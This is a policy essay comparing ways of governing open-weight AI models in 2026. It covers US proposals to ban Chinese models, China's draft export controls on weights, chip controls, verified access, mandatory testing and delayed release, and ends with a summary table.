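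In August the administration set up a framework for testing models and their cybersecurity risks, but did not publish it. Senator Mark Warner and other Democrats wrote to ask for details, Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports. Open-weight models are exempt from the review, according to *オープンウエイトは審査対象外* (2026), a column on the Japanese technology site クラウド Watch. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the public still didn't know in mid-October what the framework covered. If the column is right, officials examine models that their developers can still correct but skip those that nobody can. This may be partly because Washington can't easily make a Chinese company submit a model before publishing it.

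Congress has considered supporting open models as well as restricting them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act was introduced on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026). It would have the Commerce Department find and help remove barriers to the use of American open models, and publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries", covering privacy, censorship, safeguards and help with weapons. A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), an announcement from the sponsor's office. The bill is not law, and the next step was a vote in the full committee. The censorship assessments could also be useful outside the United States, because a community that adapts a Chinese model needs to know which topics are censored.

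In July the White House favoured banning particular Chinese models over banning them all, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. By November officials had still not restricted any Chinese AI company. They were instead discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

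On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order already excludes DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. American policy usually treats hospitals as critical infrastructure, so a health service there might have to abandon a Chinese model it had adapted.

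### Whom a ban binds

The investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. Uren (2026) recounts in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that all three chose Chinese open models partly for their flexibility. Airbnb told the investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". Companies like these have lawyers, contracts and offices that inspectors can visit. If Congress banned Kimi, Anysphere would have to rebuild its product on another base model.

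Someone who uses GLM-5.3 to extort money from hospitals already risks prison, so a further penalty for having the file would add little deterrence. They also don't need an official download page, since a copy from a foreign server works just as well. A ban would therefore deprive lawful users of most of the model's benefits while doing little to hinder determined criminals, though it would stop some careless or casual ones.

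It's also hard to say what a ban would cover. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how one would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Lawfare's example is an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published in June, built on Alibaba's Qwen. A ban that included derivatives would cover Rio's model, but exempting derivatives would make the ban easy to evade with a little fine-tuning. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban at all. US courts might also have to decide whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

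Export controls have the same weakness once weights are public, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work at the right chokepoints. The clearest one is the hardware for training the next model, which is easier to control than a file because a cluster of thousands of processors has an owner, a physical location and an electricity supply. On 16 November the Trump administration issued rules on remote access to advanced American chips, to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't import, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

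A government can also act before developers in its own country release a model, and it can regulate the companies that host large models. Regulating hosts would do less to limit deepfakes, which require only small models. Just Security expects controls to gain time but eventually fail, because people on every continent now adapt and republish open models.

Chip controls could leave a community with fewer good models to adapt, though none of these controls is aimed at the adaptation itself. The final decision rests with officials in a country where perhaps no one in the community can vote.

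The Atlantic Council essay proposes that governments "regulate conduct, not code" by prosecuting theft, fraud and abuse regardless of which model the offender used. This would not restrict local adaptation, but enforcement depends on finding the offender and begins only after someone has been harmed.

### When the makers stop publishing

A community that relies on open models has no contract for the next one. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to require export licences for the weights and core technology of advanced AI models. As ChinaTalk reads the draft, a model falls under it if it meets any one of three conditions:

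- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. No published Chinese model is thought to have reached this.
- It has at least two trillion weights. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or number of requests.

The last condition is vague enough to include almost any successful model. Companies must already register before transferring covered technology abroad. Weights that are already public are exempt, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush new releases before the rule becomes final. The draft also restricts some technology for China's minority languages, on grounds of state security.

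Beijing does not seem to be ending open release. It plans "automatic licensing" for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The commerce ministry justifies the controls by the risk of attacks on infrastructure and government systems. But officials can later narrow or withdraw an automatic licence, as The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out. Thorbecke reaches a similar view in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS treats the draft controls as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models.

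China's draft AI export controls would not cover the use of Chinese models through a website or an API, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). This works against communities that want control, because foreigners could keep renting the models, and so stay dependent on a Chinese provider, but anyone giving them the weights would need a licence. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, and the final rules may differ.

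The companies may also stop releasing weights for their own reasons. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes their strategy as giving the weights away and selling the products around them. A company that has won its customers might see less need to keep giving weights away. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts that some developers will close their models and others will stay open.

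Losing access to new open-weight models would affect many governments. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and the developers of 40 of those disclose how they built them. Nineteen of these 40 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch, and four do both. More than half of the 40 therefore depend at least partly on someone else publishing a model's weights.

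If every maker stopped releasing open models tomorrow, these projects could still run their copies and train them on new laws or a neglected dialect, but the models would become outdated. An average gap of four months behind closed models would grow to 16 months after a year without releases, and to 28 after two. A model's training on how local families talk about death would probably stay useful longer than its medical training. Meanwhile, the health service's patients would have newer models on their phones, and attackers might have them too.

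Open releases are unlikely to stop entirely while Amazon and others publish models. A partial stop would leave communities with fewer base models, which would also weaken the argument from error correction. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically only exchange one dependency for another. Dependence on open weights is milder because users keep the copies they have, but someone else still decides what to release next.

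A government can use subsidies to gain some influence over open models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government set performance and safety criteria for open models and promise tens of billions of dollars to developers that meet them, payable on delivery. He also proposes that public agencies prefer secure American open models where they need to customise them, and that closed developers sell the right to train on their models' outputs. The criteria could include removing dangerous biology from the training data. Communities would get full control of the resulting model, and the government would already have decided which dangers the developer had to address. This could be one of the better arrangements available, though it is expensive and doesn't stop anyone from publishing a worse model without the subsidy.

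### Verified users and tests before release

Anthropic gives verified defenders access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak. The companies used to choose the members themselves. In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which organisations got access to the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official said the administration does not approve releases.

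A verified hospital gets fewer refusals but can't retrain the model, so verified access is much better for defenders than for communities with unusual values. Verified access guards against hacking and biological misuse fairly well, because only vetted organisations get the most capable version and the provider can monitor how they use it. Because Mythos was limited to approved American institutions, a foreign health service could not get access, however trustworthy it was. Letting each country's own regulator vouch for its hospitals would be fairer, but the developer and its government could still refuse access.

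Mandatory testing, which Amodei proposed in July for all sufficiently capable models, could allow much more adaptation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) develops a version in which a risk assessment determines how open a release may be. A developer might publish one model in full and offer a more dangerous one only to verified users. Communities could then change any published model as they liked.

Tests for open models have to be stricter than tests for closed ones, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of models that are too dangerous to publish, and developers submit ten such models over several years. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

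1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Testing also finds only the harms that testers look for. They mostly look for hacking and weapons, so a model that passes could still be very good at turning photographs of people into fake nudes. Whoever sets the passing mark ultimately decides which models can be released, and a developer in a country without the rule can ignore it.

### Opening a model late

A gentler rule would let developers publish any model once it was old enough. Elon Musk did something like this voluntarily in August 2025, when he announced that xAI had published the weights of Grok 2.5, which he called its best model of the previous year. A law might forbid publishing a model's weights until T months after the first closed model with the same capability. If open models already trail by L months, the rule would add T − L months of delay, or none if L is larger.

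AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. A six-month rule would therefore add at most two months to that lag, and often nothing. A twelve-month rule would add five to eight months and give defenders a year to prepare.

The disadvantage for the health service is that its model would be a year behind the leading closed models, compared with perhaps half a year now. A patients' association that can afford only one graphics card might barely notice the difference, since the small models it can run may already be about a year behind. Once a model was released, both organizations could change it without asking permission.

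Somebody would have to decide when the fixed period begins. Tests give different estimates of how far behind a model like GLM-5.2 is, so a company and a regulator could each choose a benchmark that supports their position. A fixed period also suits software repairs better than biology, where it would make more sense to wait for a particular defence than for a particular date. The rule would not stop deepfakes, because the models that make them are already public.

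### Changing a model that stays closed

Communities can get some of what they want without the company releasing any weights. Through a fine-tuning service such as Nova Forge, the health service could probably teach a closed model to give a prognosis in the way local families expect, while the provider kept its means of stopping misuse. The provider would also decide which examples were acceptable and how long the adapted model stayed available. Airbnb's complaint about limited flexibility suggests that businesses run into these limits too, even when they don't object to the provider's values.

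Published behaviour specifications show people what the provider has decided. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. A customer can change many of the model's default behaviours, and a user can change some of what the customer leaves open, but neither can override OpenAI's highest rules. This helps the health service a little, because it can compare an odd answer with the published rule and tell whether the model made a mistake or OpenAI intended the answer. A specification gives outsiders grounds for a complaint, but the company can reject the complaint or rewrite the rule.

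Consultation brings the public in earlier. In a 2025 survey, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people to rank answers to sensitive questions, and their preferences largely agreed with its Model Spec. OpenAI declined some changes, including allowing political content tailored to individuals, because of the risk of targeting people on a large scale. It accepted the idea of allowing erotica for consenting adults in principle, but put off the change until it had done more work on how to offer it safely.

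The refusal over political content is a good test of the arrangement. Tailored propaganda can harm people who never use the model, and a company could make it harder to produce by keeping its filters. A campaign with open weights can produce it without anyone's approval. But the people OpenAI asked had no way to appeal, and neither did those who helped write Anthropic's experimental constitution.

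Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", where people authorise a system to hold them to goals they have chosen, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines the goals. A survey of 1,000 people is somewhere between the two. The company learns what a sample of the public wants, but those people can't consent on behalf of everyone else, and the sample may include no one from a region of a few million people. A contract or a law could bind a provider to a local assembly's decisions, though few small communities could obtain either.

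### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Local adaptation it leaves | Harms it reaches | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nearly all | Large-scale dangers from the most powerful models, mainly before release | The developer, subject to the Commission's orders |
| Ban on particular open models | None for lawful users of those models | Hidden flaws and dependence; little effect on determined criminals | The government that imposes it |
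| Controls on training chips | All of it for existing models, with fewer new ones to adapt | Future dangers from stronger models | The government that controls the chips |
| Public payment for safer open models | All of it, except what the developer removed | Dangers named in the criteria, in the models that qualify | The government before release, then whoever holds the weights |
| Verified access | Fewer refusals, but no retraining | Hacking and biological misuse by outsiders | The developer, and lately its government |
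| Mandatory testing before release | All of it for models that pass | Dangers the tests measure, where the law applies | Whoever sets the passing mark |
| Opening a set time after closed models | All of it, on older models | Dangers that people can prepare for in the time allowed | Whoever runs the clock, then whoever holds the weights |
| Fine-tuning a closed model | Much of it, within the provider's rules | Any misuse the provider notices and chooses to stop | The provider |
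| Published rules and public consultation | Influence over shared rules, with little variation between places | Whatever harms the provider agrees to restrict | The provider, unless a contract or law binds it |
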